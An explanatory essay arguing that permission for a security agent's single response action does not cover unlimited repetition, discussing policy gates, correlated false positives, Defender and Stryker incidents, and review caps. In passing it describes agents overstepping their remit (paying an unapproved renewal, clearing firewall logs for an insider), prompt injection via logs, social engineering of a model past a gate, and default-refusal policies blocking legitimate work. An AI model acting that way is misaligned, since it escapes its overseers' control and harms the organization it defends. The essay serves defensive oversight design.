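# Limits on how often an authorized security agent may repeat an action without review

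## Security agents, their response actions and how they are authorized

A security agent is an AI system that investigates security alerts and can act on the network it defends. It can isolate a laptop from the network, disable an employee's account or remove an email from every mailbox that received it, and some organizations let it act without asking a person first. They control it mainly through permissions, such as a rule that lets the agent isolate workstations but not servers. Such a rule specifies which actions the agent may take, but not how many times it may repeat one before someone checks whether the earlier ones were right.

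### From alert to response

Security agents usually work inside a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's machines and accounts for signs of attack. Monitoring software raises alerts, such as when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time, and analysts decide which alerts are real, as many are not. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in such centers. The security chiefs among them described automation as essential because of the volume of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already had a language model sorting alerts about sign-ins from distant places.

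Analysts spend much of their time investigating alerts before deciding how to respond. In Gibson's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, says this takes up to most of an hour per investigation. An agent can do much of this work. It pulls logs from several tools, compares them with lists of known threats, matches events on a machine with sign-ins around the same time, groups related alerts into one incident, and closes obvious false alarms with a reason attached. The remaining alerts go to an analyst with a summary and the evidence, or lead directly to a response action, meaning a step against the suspected attack.

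The agent acts by calling tools. Each call is a request to another program that names a function and its arguments, such as "isolate" and a laptop's identifier. Designs vary in how freely the model can word that request. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design in which the model can only pick from a closed list of intents. A separate manager program turns the chosen intent into a prepared command, checks each argument and sends the command to the machine, so the model never writes a command itself. The closed list limits which actions the model can choose but does not, on its own, limit how often it can choose the same one.

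### Response actions and the cost of a wrong one

Every response action is meant to take something away from an attacker, but when the alarm is false, an employee or a customer loses it instead. The entries below on isolation, containment and application limits follow Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, part of the manual for its Defender security products.

| Response action | Effect | Cost when the alarm was false |
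|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Cuts it off from the network, except for its link to the security service | The user loses shared files, internal systems and the web. If the machine is a server that hosts virtual machines, all of those lose the network too |
| Contain a device | Makes other protected machines refuse traffic to and from it | Colleagues lose whatever the device provided. If it is a router, they may lose their connection |
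| Restrict applications | Lets only files with a Microsoft-issued signature run | The user's other programs stop opening |
| Disable an account | Suspends sign-in | The person loses mail, files and every system behind that sign-in until an administrator restores it |
| Block an address or domain | Stops traffic to it | Everyone who uses that site or supplier loses it at once |
| Stop a program | Ends a running process | Unsaved work disappears, along with any service the program provided |
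| Delete a message | Removes it from mailboxes | A genuine message vanishes, and comes back only if somebody kept a copy |

Isolation counts as one of the milder actions because an administrator can reverse it with one button, though this does not always work. Microsoft warns that an isolated machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN, a private tunnel into the company network, can also lose contact with the security service, and that machines behind web proxies may fail to recover. For machines that stop responding, Microsoft supplies a script that forces a release, but each script works on only one machine and expires after three days. Isolation can also take effect late. If a laptop is offline when the order is sent, Defender retries for up to three days, so a laptop closed on Friday may lose its network connection on Monday.

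People who do this work disagree about how much such harm matters. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is the bigger risk, since a wrongly locked account is "not a big deal" and an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. A manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look a lot like data theft. The first analyst's argument holds for a single account, but it assumes an administrator has time to fix the mistake, which becomes less likely as mistakes accumulate.

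### Automatic response before language models

Automated security responses predate language models. Firewalls have long blocked traffic without human approval, and security teams have for years run playbooks, which are scripts that carry out a fixed series of steps when a certain alert fires. People write those steps in advance.

AI was used to detect intrusions before it was used to respond to them. A joint report by Georgetown University's CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, found that most AI work in cybersecurity had focused on detecting intrusions so that people could choose a response. Its opening example is HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers on the eve of the invasion. Engineers had analyzed it within hours, but it was still disabling computers at least a month into the war. The researchers wanted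 systems that could both detect and respond to attacks, but found none in operational use.

Automatic response has since become an ordinary product feature. Microsoft Defender includes automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from machines, accounts, email and applications into one incident, identifies which of these the attacker controls, and isolates machines or disables accounts during the attack. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams might hesitate to use it because such actions can affect the business. To address this concern, it relies mostly on precision. It reports confidence of 99% or higher for containment actions, tests new detectors in an audit mode before release, and lets the customer's staff undo every action.

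Slankamenac told Gibson that language models add the ability to read context from different sources and choose between possible actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invoice-processing office whose document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee recognizes the renewal as a new commitment and asks a superior. Conventional software stops because renewals fall outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing would help it finish the invoices, and try to pay. Similarly, a security agent responding to an alert about one laptop may conclude that six others look similar and isolate those too, whereas a playbook does so only if its author included that step.

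### How a request gets permission

A hypothetical company has 4,000 machines. Its security agent may isolate any workstation it judges compromised, and company policy sets no limit on how many it may isolate.

That permission is recorded as a grant, which names an action, its permitted targets and any conditions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a grant as part of the user's authority that the user gives the agent under stated conditions and within the organization's policy. They distinguish a grant from the availability of a tool. An agent may have a working connection to the isolation tool and still lack permission to use it on a server.

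The agent should not enforce its own grant, because it reads emails and logs that an attacker may have written, and an instruction hidden in them can steer it. The check belongs in a policy gate, which is software outside the agent that examines each proposed call and allows, refuses or holds it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial version that intercepts traffic between agents and their tools and lets security staff change the rules without changing the agent's code.

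Suppose the invented company's agent concludes that workstation 0417, in accounts, is running an attacker's program. The decision then goes as follows.

1. The agent calls the isolation tool with the workstation's identifier, and the gate intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. The gate describes the request to a policy engine. In *Authorization API 1.0* (2026), by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, a technical standard for this exchange, the description has a subject (the agent), an action (isolate), a resource (workstation 0417) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day.
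3. The engine compares the description with the grant. The subject is the right agent, the action is isolation, the target is a workstation, and the agent has marked it as compromised.
4. The engine returns its answer, which in this standard is either true or false. Some designs have a third answer that holds the call for a person.
5. The answer here is true, so the gate lets the call through and workstation 0417 loses its network.

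This form of question is well established. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies as a policy check on the attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions. In Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's gate, the question is "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?", where the principal is whoever makes the request.

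The agent moves to workstation 0418, and then to 0419. The gate repeats the five steps for each, and each passes. The third request contains no information about the earlier ones. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems are stateless, meaning that they keep no record between requests and rely on the caller to supply every relevant fact. Their standard lets a caller bundle many requests into one message, but the engine still evaluates each request independently. If a message requests 300 isolations, the engine evaluates each one but does not evaluate whether all 300 together should be allowed.

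*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a gate that always makes the same decision from the same inputs. It uses no language model or outside state to evaluate a request, so an attacker cannot talk it into a different decision. In a public test with a $5,000 bounty, social engineering worked on the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while all 879 attempts failed under a restrictive one. But the paper's sample credential also includes a daily cap of $25,000 and a limit of 60 calls per minute, which the gate cannot apply by looking at a single payment or call. Another component has to keep the running totals and supply them with the request.

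A few gates do take earlier actions into account. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a system that includes some counters of recent calls in its description of each call. One of its six groups of rules, quota, limits how often a caller may act, for example to three calls per minute. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a gate whose rules depend on what the agent has already done, so it can block the agent from sending an email until the agent has read the inbox.

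A gate with a counter can count only the calls that reach it. Oathpost can intercept a call at four places. Shaw found that at one of them, a hook for coding agents, a call with an integer of 2<sup>53</sup> or more never reached the policy engine. Under the default setting the call went ahead anyway, so a quota would not have counted it.

### Authority, autonomy and review

Authority is what an agent may do, and autonomy is how independently it may do it. Either can be changed without changing the other. The invented company's agent has authority over every workstation and needs nobody's consent to use it. The company could reduce the agent's autonomy by having an analyst approve each isolation, or narrow its authority to, for example, laptops in the sales department. It should record either choice in writing, for instance in a table with a row for each kind of work.

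Less autonomy means more review. Review is a check by a person or a separate system, and much depends on when it happens.

Reviewing an action before the agent takes it can prevent a mistake. Zhou and Zhang call this an approval, an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer. But waiting for approval causes delay, which is serious when an attack moves in minutes. Slankamenac complains that a team that automates its investigations gets the old delay back if one person must approve every response. He would match the check to the consequences, requiring little or no approval for gathering evidence or isolating a single machine. He would require explicit approval for some steps that are hard to reverse or that reach across the network, and ban others.

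Reviewing actions afterwards does not delay the agent. An analyst reads the log the next morning and releases any machines the agent should not have isolated. Slankamenac imagines company leaders accepting that perhaps one or two percent of automatic actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an action as reversible as isolation, at least while the agent takes only a few actions between reviews.

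A company can also require a review after each batch of actions. With a batch size of 20, the agent can disconnect 20 workstations from the network without delay, but an analyst must check the results before it can disconnect any more.

OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before somebody else has to make another decision. The guide also advises companies to limit automated response to "pre-approved, well-bounded containment actions". The invented company has approved isolation in advance and limited it by type of machine. But if its analysts don't read the log until the next morning, the maximum completed effect is the isolation of every workstation the company owns.

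## Why permission for one action does not settle permission for many

The hypothetical company decided that its agent may isolate any workstation it judges compromised. Allowing the agent to isolate all 4,000 workstations is a separate decision, and the argument for this distinction has four premises.

1. A grant rests on somebody's judgment of a single act.
2. The harm of many acts need not equal the harm of one act multiplied by their number.
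3. Errors share causes, so wrong actions tend to come together.
4. A high count is itself evidence that something unusual is happening.

If these premises hold, a person who has approved one isolation has not considered what matters about the hundredth, so somebody has to decide separately how many to allow. The argument applies equally to a well-built agent, a script or a tired administrator, though an agent reaches the hundredth isolation much sooner.

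### What the approval covered

A security chief who agrees to automatic isolation probably has in mind a case like the one Microsoft used to introduce the feature in Defender. An employee of QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file, and two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts about the machine within the same second. Defender assessed the attack as limited to that machine, with no sign of spreading, and had isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first alert. Almost anybody would accept one employee losing network access for a while to remove an attacker's foothold.

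Someone who approves such an action weighs the harm of one isolation against its benefit. The written rule then refers to "any workstation", which can mean each workstation considered by itself or all of them together. The same ambiguity arises when an office lets its staff take any Friday off, which does not mean it has agreed to everyone being away next Friday.

The usual ways of narrowing a permission still leave it unclear how often an action may be repeated. Microsoft restricts automatic isolation to workstations and ends each isolation after a set time, which limits the damage from any one isolation. In an alert about device-management software, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a role's permissions by the actions it can take and the users and devices it can apply them to. A role can fit that description and still have no limit on how many times it can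 act.

A rule without a number doesn't show whether the company's security chief considered 4,000 isolations and accepted them or never considered them. A defender of the original rule could argue that she accepted any number, because the company knew how many machines it had and she could have written "up to 50" but didn't. She may have, but if so, the company loses nothing by writing "no limit" into the grant, and anyone who reads it later will know that somebody made the choice. The first premise therefore requires fairly little, since the company can still choose a very high limit or none.

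### Harm that does not add up evenly

Suppose the company has five administrators and the agent wrongly disables one of their accounts. The other four can restore it in a few minutes. If the agent disables all five, nobody is left to restore the accounts or reverse the agent's other mistakes. Disabling the fifth account does more harm than disabling the first only because the other four are already disabled.

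Locking out all of a company's administrators can give an attacker power over the company. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reports that an engineer locked an industrial company's administrators out of its network in 2023. The lockout came with a $750,000 extortion demand, and case records describe plans to target thousands of computers. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. An agent that mistakenly disables every administrator's account would leave a company in a similar position, though without the extortion demand.

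Repair is another reason why harm can grow faster than the count. Say that one analyst checks and releases wrongly isolated machines one after another, at *t* minutes each. The first user waits *t* minutes, the second waits 2*t*, and the *n*th waits *nt*. Together they lose

*t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 minutes.

If one analyst releases wrongly isolated machines one at a time, at five minutes each, staff lose about four and a half hours to 10 wrong isolations and nearly 42,000 hours to a thousand. A hundred times as many mistakes lead to about 9,000 times as much lost time because each machine waits for those ahead of it in the queue. More analysts would shorten the queue, and a button that releases every machine at once would nearly eliminate it. But an analyst can safely press that button only after working out that all the isolations were wrong, which is hard to do during what looks like an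 attack.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of actions. Once the agent has isolated the server that a department depends on, isolating the department's workstations does little further harm, because their users already could not work. Whether harm grows faster or more slowly than the number of actions, the harm from one action is a poor guide to the total.

Microsoft partly accepts that the same action can do more harm on some machines than on others. Fenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, writes that "not all assets are equal" and singles out systems such as domain controllers, the servers that check sign-ins on a Windows network. For these, Microsoft offers partial containment, which blocks the attacker's activity while the server keeps working. One could conclude that if the critical machines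 are protected, the agent can act freely on the rest, with no limit on how many times it acts.

Putting specific machines out of the agent's reach works for machines that are critical by themselves. It doesn't work for things that become critical only when enough of their substitutes are gone, such as the administrators' accounts or the 60 interchangeable workstations in a call center. The company could sensibly solve the administrator problem by putting one emergency account out of the agent's reach. But no single call-center workstation is critical. The company needs most of them to keep working, so it has to limit how many the agent can take out of service.

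### One fault, many wrong actions

Microsoft's 99% figure for automatic isolation measures precision, the share of isolations that were correct. On average, one isolation in 100 is therefore of a healthy machine, which adds up to 10 wrong isolations in every 1,000.

The average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If each of the 1,000 isolations has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the total will almost always be close to 10. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a fault that makes all 1,000 wrong, and that otherwise every isolation is right. The average is still 10, but the company gets either no errors or 1,000.

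| For 1,000 isolations at 99% precision | Separate errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is wrong | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 are wrong | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Worst result worth planning for | A little over 20 | 1,000 |
| Wrong before the first review, with a cap of 20 | Usually 0 or 1 | 20, if the fault is present |

The last row shows that this part of the argument for a cap depends on errors sharing causes. With a shared fault, the agent wrongly isolates 20 machines, an analyst checks a few, finds them all healthy and stops the agent. The worst case falls from 1,000 wrong isolations to 20. With separate errors, the analyst will probably find nothing wrong in the first batch (the chance that all 20 are correct is 82%) and will let the agent continue. After 50 batches, the company has the same 10 wrong isolations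 it would have had without a cap, although it has fixed some of them sooner.

They don't have to share causes completely. For *n* actions that each have probability *p* of being wrong, and a correlation *ρ* between the errors of any two of them, the variance of the number wrong is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

At 99% precision, an average of 10 in 1,000 isolations will be wrong, whether or not the errors are correlated. The standard deviation of that count is about 3 if the errors are uncorrelated, about 32 if the correlation is only 0.1, and about 99 if it is perfect. A published precision figure is therefore a poor guide to how many isolations could be wrong on a bad day, and Microsoft gives no correlation with its 99% figure.

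There is good evidence that security errors share causes. On April 30, 2026, an update to Microsoft Defender began flagging genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows relies on root certificates to check that websites and programs are what they appear to be. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed the certificates from some machines, and that some organizations took the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt their systems. DigiCert had just revoked 60 certificates after a security incident, and Microsoft, trying to protect its customers quickly, wrote the detection rule too broadly. Hanspal (2026), giving DigiCert's account in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, also attributes the error to Microsoft's detection logic.

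In a similar fault the previous November, a Defender update caused false detections across York University within about a day (York University, 2025). This fault was mostly an annoyance, with repeated notifications and perhaps some disabled webcams.

The closest case to a security agent's work happened in April 2025 in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. Microsoft found that it had been recording some users' sign-in tokens in its logs by mistake, and it canceled those tokens as a precaution. The cancellation set off alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that accounts locked automatically in many organizations, including accounts of people who sign in without a password. Administrators blamed a newly installed Microsoft app called MACE, while Microsoft attributed the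 lockouts to the canceled tokens. Under either explanation, a single mistake at Microsoft locked out users across these organizations.

None of these mistakes came from a language model, but a security agent that acts on alerts like these will also act on the errors in them. It can also make errors of its own. The same model with the same instructions processes every alert in the company, so if it misinterprets one kind of log entry, it will do so on every machine that produces that entry.

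Vendors correct such faults quickly, but whether that makes a cap unnecessary depends on how fast the agent acts before the correction. Microsoft's false alerts about leaked credentials went out over five hours. An agent that isolated one machine a minute in response to such alerts would have disconnected 300 before they stopped.

A cap limits the damage to 20 only if the person who reviews those 20 recognizes the fault, and the organizations that rebuilt healthy computers after the DigiCert update did not recognize it. A reviewer who trusts the same alerts as the agent will repeat the agent's mistake, so the review has to include some independent evidence, such as a look at the machine itself or a search for other companies reporting the same alert.

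### A test in which the defense disabled every account

An attacker may also create the shared cause on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training and research organization, describes this as an attack technique. The attacker disrupts the network indirectly, by raising an automatic defense's confidence that an attack is under way until the defense's own containment measures shut people out.

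CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a test network that Enriquez built with 18 user identities and protected with Defender's automatic attack disruption. Enriquez simulated an intruder's activity across several of the identities. Once Defender's confidence level passed its threshold, it disabled all 18, including the domain administrator account, which controls the whole Windows network, and nobody could get into the domain any more.

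Enriquez had seen a milder version in a real organization in the spring of 2025. An employee entered a password on a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The organization would have wanted this response, but its analysts did not realize that Defender was responsible and mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack. They called in the security leadership before someone found the explanation. Enriquez counts the incident as evidence both that automatic containment interrupts attacks well and that its effects can confuse the people it protects.

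Defender disabled all 18 identities in the test network, which shows that this outcome is possible and that nothing in those settings prevented it. Any working limit set as a share of all accounts would have stopped Defender earlier. A limit set as a fixed number, say 50 accounts, might have existed without being reached in so small a network. The test therefore can't establish that Defender would disable 4,000 accounts in a company that had 4,000. It also doesn't show how often attackers try this or how often they would succeed against a carefully configured system.

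Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, told CSO Online that automatic isolation is an old idea and is most useful to organizations with few security staff. He added that companies have to tune it, because attackers can otherwise use it to disrupt the accounts of the administrators who would respond to the attack. Organizations with few security staff are probably also the least likely to have someone with time to tune it.

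Microsoft had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to keep automatic attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and even a few extra minutes can help an attacker. For customers who want more control, it recommends excluding particular users, devices or addresses.

This is reasonable advice about whether to use the feature, and Enriquez's result is not a reason to switch it off. But the advice doesn't settle how many actions the feature may take. The controls described in Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* select targets, and none of them limits the number of actions. Microsoft warns customers in the same document against excluding anything, because exclusions weaken the protection. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption acts without approval even at the automation levels named "Semi",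 which require approval for some or all repairs. A company can reverse an action only if someone who can sign in notices that it needs reversing.

### A high count as evidence

The fourth premise is about what an observer can learn from the number of actions alone. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that use the same security agent, each company isolates 100 machines over an ordinary year, about two a week, and all 10,000 isolations are correct. In the same year, one company has a real outbreak and needs 100 extra isolations at once. Another receives a bad detection rule, and its agent isolates 100 healthy machines at once.

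Of 10,200 isolations, 10,100 were correct, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 99% precision. But someone who knows only that an agent has just ordered 100 isolations at once should put the chance that they are correct at 50%, because this happened twice and was a mistake once. The 99% figure comes almost entirely from ordinary weeks, which provide no information about batches this large.

The proportions are invented, and genuine outbreaks could be far more common than mass false alarms, or less common. The general point holds for other proportions too. When the count is far outside its usual range, either a serious attack is under way or something has gone wrong with the agent or its evidence. The person who wrote the grant was thinking of ordinary weeks, not of either situation.

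The cyberattack on Stryker, a US maker of medical technology, shows that the number of commands can reveal an attack even when each command looks normal. An IT department that manages laptops and phones through Microsoft's Intune software can erase one remotely, for example after an employee leaves a phone in a taxi. On March 11, 2026, attackers used this ability against Stryker. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they gained administrator-level access to Intune and wiped data from thousands of company laptops, phones and other devices. The news site teiss gives an estimate of 80,000 devices and reports that the attackers had created a new administrator account with control over everything.

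The sources describe the attack differently. CISA's alert, to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed, connects it with the misuse of legitimate management software. In its *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker doesn't describe the wiping. It first ruled out malware and later mentioned a malicious file that the attackers used to hide their activity. The US Justice Department, which linked the attackers to Iran's intelligence ministry, called it a "destructive malware attack". The attackers could have used the file and also misused Intune, and no source offers another explanation for the wiped devices.

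No AI agent took part, and the attackers stole the authority that a security agent would have been given. But each of the thousands of wipes would have passed a separate check, because each used an administrator's account to run a permitted command on a company device. A lost phone could explain one wipe, but not thousands on the same day. Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping stopped for a time, some patients' operations were rescheduled, and the company later reported a material effect on its quarterly earnings, as Cybersecurity Dive noted.

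CISA's remedy was to require a second administrator to approve each sensitive action, such as a wipe, regardless of how many came before. This suits wiping, which companies do rarely and can't undo. It would suit isolation less well, because waiting for approval removes the speed that makes automatic isolation useful. It is uncertain whether a cap would have saved Stryker, since attackers who can create their own administrator account may also be able to raise the cap, unless somebody else controls it.

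### If an outbreak needs 500 isolations

The hardest objection to a cap on repeated actions is that each repetition may be justified. Suppose an attacker has infected 500 workstations and the agent may isolate only 20 without review. Isolating the first 20 is justified. The twenty-first is just as infected, so it is hard to see why permission would stop there. If each isolation is justified, then so are all 500, and the cap only leaves 480 infected machines on the network.

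Attacks on this scale happen. Microsoft (2026) describes one in which Defender blocked some of an attacker's accounts, along with thousands of attempts to sign in and move between machines, but the attacker still held other privileged accounts. On the fifth day he used them to change Group Policy, a Windows feature that sends settings to many machines at once. He first switched off Defender's protections and then distributed ransomware. The defenders' problem in that case was that they had contained too little. SANS reports on an attack in which an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands and took four days to go from first exploring the network to a full attack. It estimates that AI gains privileges and moves from machine to machine at roughly 47 times the human pace. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online, thinks human response times are effectively obsolete.

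The objection has a gap, because the agent knows only that each of the 500 machines is probably infected, and a high probability for each doesn't make it probable that all of them are. At 99% precision with independent errors, the chance that all 500 isolations are correct is less than 1%. This is closely related to the lottery paradox in philosophy, in which one can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will.

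If the errors were independent, about five of the 500 isolations would be wrong, and stopping an outbreak is well worth leaving five employees without a network for an afternoon. If errors were always independent and harm always added up evenly, the objector would be right and the company should let the agent continue. The reply to the objection depends on the possibility that a single fault causes many errors. Before the first isolation, the company could be facing either an outbreak, in which nearly all 500 actions are correct, or a fault, in which nearly all are wrong. The evidence for the five-hundredth machine comes from the same detectors and model as the evidence for the first, so more alerts of the same kind do little to show which one it is.

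Reviewing the first 20 isolations can distinguish a real attack from a fault in detection. If an analyst picks five of those machines at random, examines them directly and finds an attacker's program on each, this rules out a fault that produces only false alarms. The remaining 480 isolations then have better support than the first 20 had, and the analyst can allow the agent to carry them out together. An attacker could still mix a few real infections with many false alarms, which is a reason to choose the five at random and to check again later. Permission for the 480 comes from the review, because the original grant could not supply it.

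Some vendors already describe their products in these terms. In *The Speed Problem*, the technology company WWT compares its own design to a 1924 loom that stopped when a thread broke. The system is intended to contain threats without waiting for anyone, but it must hand over to a person once it passes a threshold. The loom comparison is not evidence of how well that handover works during an attack.

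The objection still largely holds when nobody is available to review the agent's actions. If ransomware starts encrypting files at three on a Sunday morning and the analyst on call sleeps through the alarm, a cap of 20 may well do the company more harm than the agent's mistakes would have. So a company that adopts a cap must also decide in advance what the agent should do when it reaches the cap and gets no answer.

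## Why a policy cannot list every action an agent might take

A company's security staff cannot replace a single numerical limit with a list of every situation the agent might face and rules for whether and how often it may act in each. There are too many situations, and some depend on facts that nobody knows until the agent is at work.

### How the cases multiply

The hypothetical company's agent has 12 response actions. The staff sort the company's assets into five classes, the agent's confidence into four bands, and the week into three periods (working hours, nights and weekends). Deciding each combination separately would mean 12 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 decisions. At a minute each, that would take 12 hours, or less if the staff skip combinations that make no sense, such as deleting a message from a router.

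The list becomes unmanageable once it has to cover sequences of actions.

| What the staff would have to decide | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent may take one action | 12 × 5 × 4 × 3 | 720 |
| Whether it may take five actions in a given order, ignoring the circumstances | 12<sup>5</sup> | 248,832 |
| The same, with the circumstances of each action | 720<sup>5</sup> | About 193 trillion |
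| Which of the 4,000 workstations it may isolate together | 2<sup>4,000</sup> | A number with 1,205 digits |

At a minute per case, the second row alone would occupy one person for about two working years.

People write policies as broad rules instead of listing every case. A single rule against acting on servers without approval covers 144 of the 720 cases. The order of actions often doesn't matter, and ignoring it reduces the 248,832 sequences to 4,368 combinations. So the size of the list doesn't by itself make a policy impossible. But whoever writes a broad rule accepts every case it covers, including those they never imagined. The company has already done this once, with the phrase "any workstation".

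Repetition is one of the easier things to restrict in advance. Of the 248,832 five-action sequences possible with 12 actions, only 12 repeat the same action throughout, and setting a limit for each action would restrict those and all longer runs. Similarly, a rule that allows 20 workstation isolations before a review determines which sets of workstations an agent may isolate without one, even though there are too many possible sets for anyone to assess individually.

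### Scripts, new targets and the order of actions

Some tools have no definite list of uses. If the agent can run scripts on a machine, the single policy entry "run script" covers copying a log, stopping a program and erasing the disk. The gate can check each script before it runs, but Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether it will have a given effect. A gate can still recognize many dangerous scripts. The company can also allow only scripts that its staff prepared, as in the closed-list design described earlier, but this gives up some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

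Even an ordinary permission can allow more than its purpose requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permission covers both.

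Targets can also be unknown in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to a chat account, but this is unknown until the agent opens the email. Security work is usually like this. The agent examines workstation 0417 and finds a program sending data to an address registered yesterday. It should block that address, which a list written last month could not have included.

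A policy can describe targets without naming them, for example as "any address that an infected machine contacts". But then what the rule permits depends on which machines the agent judges to be infected. An attacker who controls one of those machines could make it contact the company's payroll provider so that the agent blocks the provider.

A list of permitted single actions can't prevent other harms that come from the order of actions. Suppose the agent deletes a suspicious message from every mailbox, keeps a copy in quarantine, and later empties the quarantine to free up space. Both steps are routine, but if the message was genuine, it is now permanently lost. If the agent had emptied the quarantine first, the copy would have survived. The Australian agency and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in ways nobody anticipated and turn minor errors into major problems.

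### Refusing whatever is not on the list

The traditional way to limit an agent is to list what it may do and refuse everything else. Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to automated cyber defense in *REGARD*, before most security products contained language models. They borrowed the military idea of rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fight. Their software sits between the component that plans a response and the one that carries it out.

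Each REGARD rule specifies the source of a request, the type of action, the part of the system it affects, and a verdict: allow, deny, or allow and log. The rules are meant to separate actions the system may take automatically from those that need an operator's confirmation and those it must never take. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. If no rule matches, the software refuses the request. Panigrahi and colleagues consider this default safer than a list of forbidden actions, but acknowledge that it burdens the experts who have to write and maintain rules for every possible action.

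Their demonstrations used a web system and a network management system, with two rules for each. All four rules forbid something, such as deleting web content or adding a firewall rule. Because the software already refuses anything not on its list of permitted actions, these rules have no effect, and with only these rules the defense could not have taken any action. The demonstrations show that the matching works, but they don't test the difficult part, which is writing enough permissions for the defense to be useful.

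*ActGov* (2026) provides some evidence of how much work default refusal can block when the list doesn't fit the work. It tested policies that a language model had learned from examples, on a benchmark of agent tasks called AgentDyn. With no defense and no attack, the agent completed 76.7% of tasks. A policy learned from the same benchmark reduced this to 60%, and one learned from a different benchmark reduced it to 10%. No attack succeeded under the second policy, because the agent could do so little. A security agent that cannot act may leave an attacker on the network, which is worse than the time a user loses when an office assistant refuses a task.

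Default refusal also does not limit repetition, because isolating a workstation stays on the company's list however often the agent does it. A REGARD rule has no field for a count, although a programmer could put a counter in a custom handler that the rule calls. Default refusal does work well with a repetition limit written into the list. If the entry reads "isolate workstations, up to 20 between reviews", the gate refuses the twenty-first isolation because the list no longer covers it.

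### Sorting actions by consequence

A company can sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone, instead of listing every case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

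Grouping actions into a few classes saves a great deal of work. Adding a thirteenth action to the company's agent would create 60 new cases and more than 122,000 new sequences of five actions, but the staff would only have to decide which class the new action belongs to.

One published template for security teams turns this approach into a table with a row for each kind of work, such as isolating machines or removing phishing emails. Each row records five decisions:

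- how independently the agent may act
- who answers for its actions
- where a person approves, overrides or reverses them
- what harm remains possible, and what limits it
- which events reopen the decision, and when it expires

An agent can have one of five levels of independence. At the first, a person does everything. At the second, the agent only advises. At the third, it acts with approval for each action. At the fourth, it acts on its own within stated limits, and at the fifth, it acts on its own with an audit afterwards. The template sets the level separately for reading, changing, sending, spending and deleting. An action counts as a change if the agent can restore the earlier state without a saved copy. Isolation is therefore a change, but ending a program is a deletion because whatever the program held in memory is lost.

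None of the five decisions is a count, but at the fourth level the company has to write down how far the agent may go, and those limits can include a number, as they do in the template's example for isolation. At first, an analyst approves every isolation. After a quarter without mistakes, the agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own if the detection is highly reliable. The company may withdraw this permission after two wrong isolations in a quarter.

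That example is closer to a limit on repetition than most published advice, but the limit applies to each incident separately. A bad detection rule could open a separate incident for each of the company's 4,000 workstations, and the agent could isolate them all without exceeding five in any incident. The count of wrong isolations wouldn't stop the agent in time, because somebody has to notice the mistakes first. At the highest level, the template requires only an audit, not a stated limit.

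A more general weakness of classes is that staff assign an action to a class by considering a single use of it, although a thousand isolations are much harder to reverse than one.

### Having a model write the policy

If people can't write rules for every task in advance, a language model could write them for each task as it arrives. Shi and colleagues built a system called Progent that does this.

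1. The model reads the user's request and writes a first policy, which permits only a search for that one email. The gate blocks every call that matches no rule.
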